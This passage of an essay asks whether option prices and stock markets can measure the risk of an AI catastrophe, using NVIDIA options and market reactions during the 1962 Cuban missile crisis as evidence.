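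To turn this into an actual probability, one has to know how the rest of the market would do in the crash. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, weight each outcome by the market's return raised to the power of investors' risk aversion. Say the risk-neutral probability that an AI company's shares crash is 20%, and risk aversion is 2. If the whole market would halve in that crash and otherwise gain 10%, the actual probability is

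(0.2 × 0.5²) / (0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 1.1²) = 4.9%

If the market would do equally well with or without the crash, the actual probability is 20%. Martin and Shi explain that the prices of existing options don't show how a company's shares and the market will move together, so a further assumption is needed.

In January 2026, when NVIDIA shares were trading at about $184, the blog Entropic Thoughts used option prices to estimate a roughly 10% chance that the shares would close below $100 at least once that year. Such a fall could happen without AI hurting anyone. The most likely causes include disappointing progress in AI, weak demand for chips and a general fall in share prices. A put option on NVIDIA pays out if AI turns out to be less powerful than investors hoped, which is close to the opposite of an AI catastrophe.

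Most options expire within two or three years, and many of the most closely watched expire within days. OptionMetrics, which sells options data, used five-day contracts to track the price of protection against a crash. In October, this price rose for the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 but stayed fairly flat for the rest of the index. In August 2026, NVIDIA options implied a 5.4% move in the share price, up or down, on the day after the company's quarterly results, according to Wealth Professional's *Options traders brace for US$280 billion Nvidia swing*. These prices are useful to shareholders but contain little information about what AI might do in the 2030s.

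Even over short periods, options can cover only losses that the financial system survives. A put on the whole market is worthless after extinction, and after a lesser disaster its owner gets paid only if someone is still able to pay. *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer 2021) makes this point about nuclear war, which could destroy both New York and Chicago.

### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis, which Finer studies, is the best historical test of how share prices respond to the threat of sudden mass death. On the evening of October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that he was prepared to risk nuclear war to get the missiles removed. US shares fell 2.63% the next day. They had fallen further, by 6.95%, on May 28 that year, for reasons that one writer who followed the crash called unfathomable.

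*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) quotes a journalist's estimate that shares fell by about 7% over the whole Cuban missile crisis and had mostly recovered by the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. In Canada, shares fell further on eleven other days between 1960 and 1965 than at the height of the crisis. In Mexico, they rose on the day after Kennedy's speech.

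The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) suggests that the world may not have been as close to war as historians believe, since the S&P 500 "flatlined" during the crisis. "Flatlined" overstates how calm investors were, because share prices fell on October 23. The argument also holds only if share prices would have fallen much further had the danger been real.

Econlib (2017) draws the opposite lesson, that a small market reaction to a risk of apocalypse shouldn't reassure anyone. If nuclear war would have made shares worthless, a 2.63% fall could reflect an increase of 2.63 percentage points in the chance of war. With that much risk in each of 26 crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 50%.

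Treasury bill yields suggest that investors weren't thinking about extinction. If they had seen a 2.63% chance that everyone would die within four weeks, a bill due in four weeks should have lost 2.63% of its value, raising its annualized yield by more than 30 percentage points. According to Finer, the yield fell by about half a basis point. Fear of a survivable war should also have moved the yield, unless investors expected the bills to lose just enough value to cancel the extra demand for safety. The simplest explanation is that Treasury bill traders thought war was very unlikely.

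But some investors seem to have considered what a nuclear war would destroy. Finer found that shares of companies headquartered in the ten largest metropolitan areas, the most likely targets, fell by 0.73 percentage points more than other shares on October 23. Among larger companies the gap was 0.99 points, and it shrank as the crisis eased. Companies in big cities tended to do worse whenever the market fell, but the gap that day was unusually large even after accounting for this. If investors had expected everyone to die, the location of a company's headquarters wouldn't have mattered. The gap is therefore evidence that markets can price a survivable catastrophe, and it fits a 1963 survey in which most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war.

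The size of the overall fall is harder to explain. Finer estimates from surveys of college graduates that people saw about a 9% chance that a crisis of this kind would end in nuclear war. Finer's model can reconcile this with the small fall in share prices only if investors are less averse to risk than finance researchers usually assume. Alternatively, investors may have underreacted, or the people who set prices may have been less worried than the people who answered surveys.

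Investors may also have priced in much of the danger before Kennedy spoke. In Finer's model, shares fall by about 4.6% when relations between the superpowers turn from calm to tense, and by only 2.6% when a tense period becomes a crisis. US newspapers had reported on Soviet weapons in Cuba for months, and Burdekin and Siklos think these reports may have contributed to the market's decline earlier in the year. An event study of the days around Kennedy's speech would miss any such earlier reaction.

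Burdekin and Siklos add that anyone who bet on a market collapse caused by all-out nuclear war would probably have died in it. Similarly, Finer writes that a professional fund manager who sold shares because of the danger could expect little benefit if war came, and would have to explain the poor returns to clients if it didn't.
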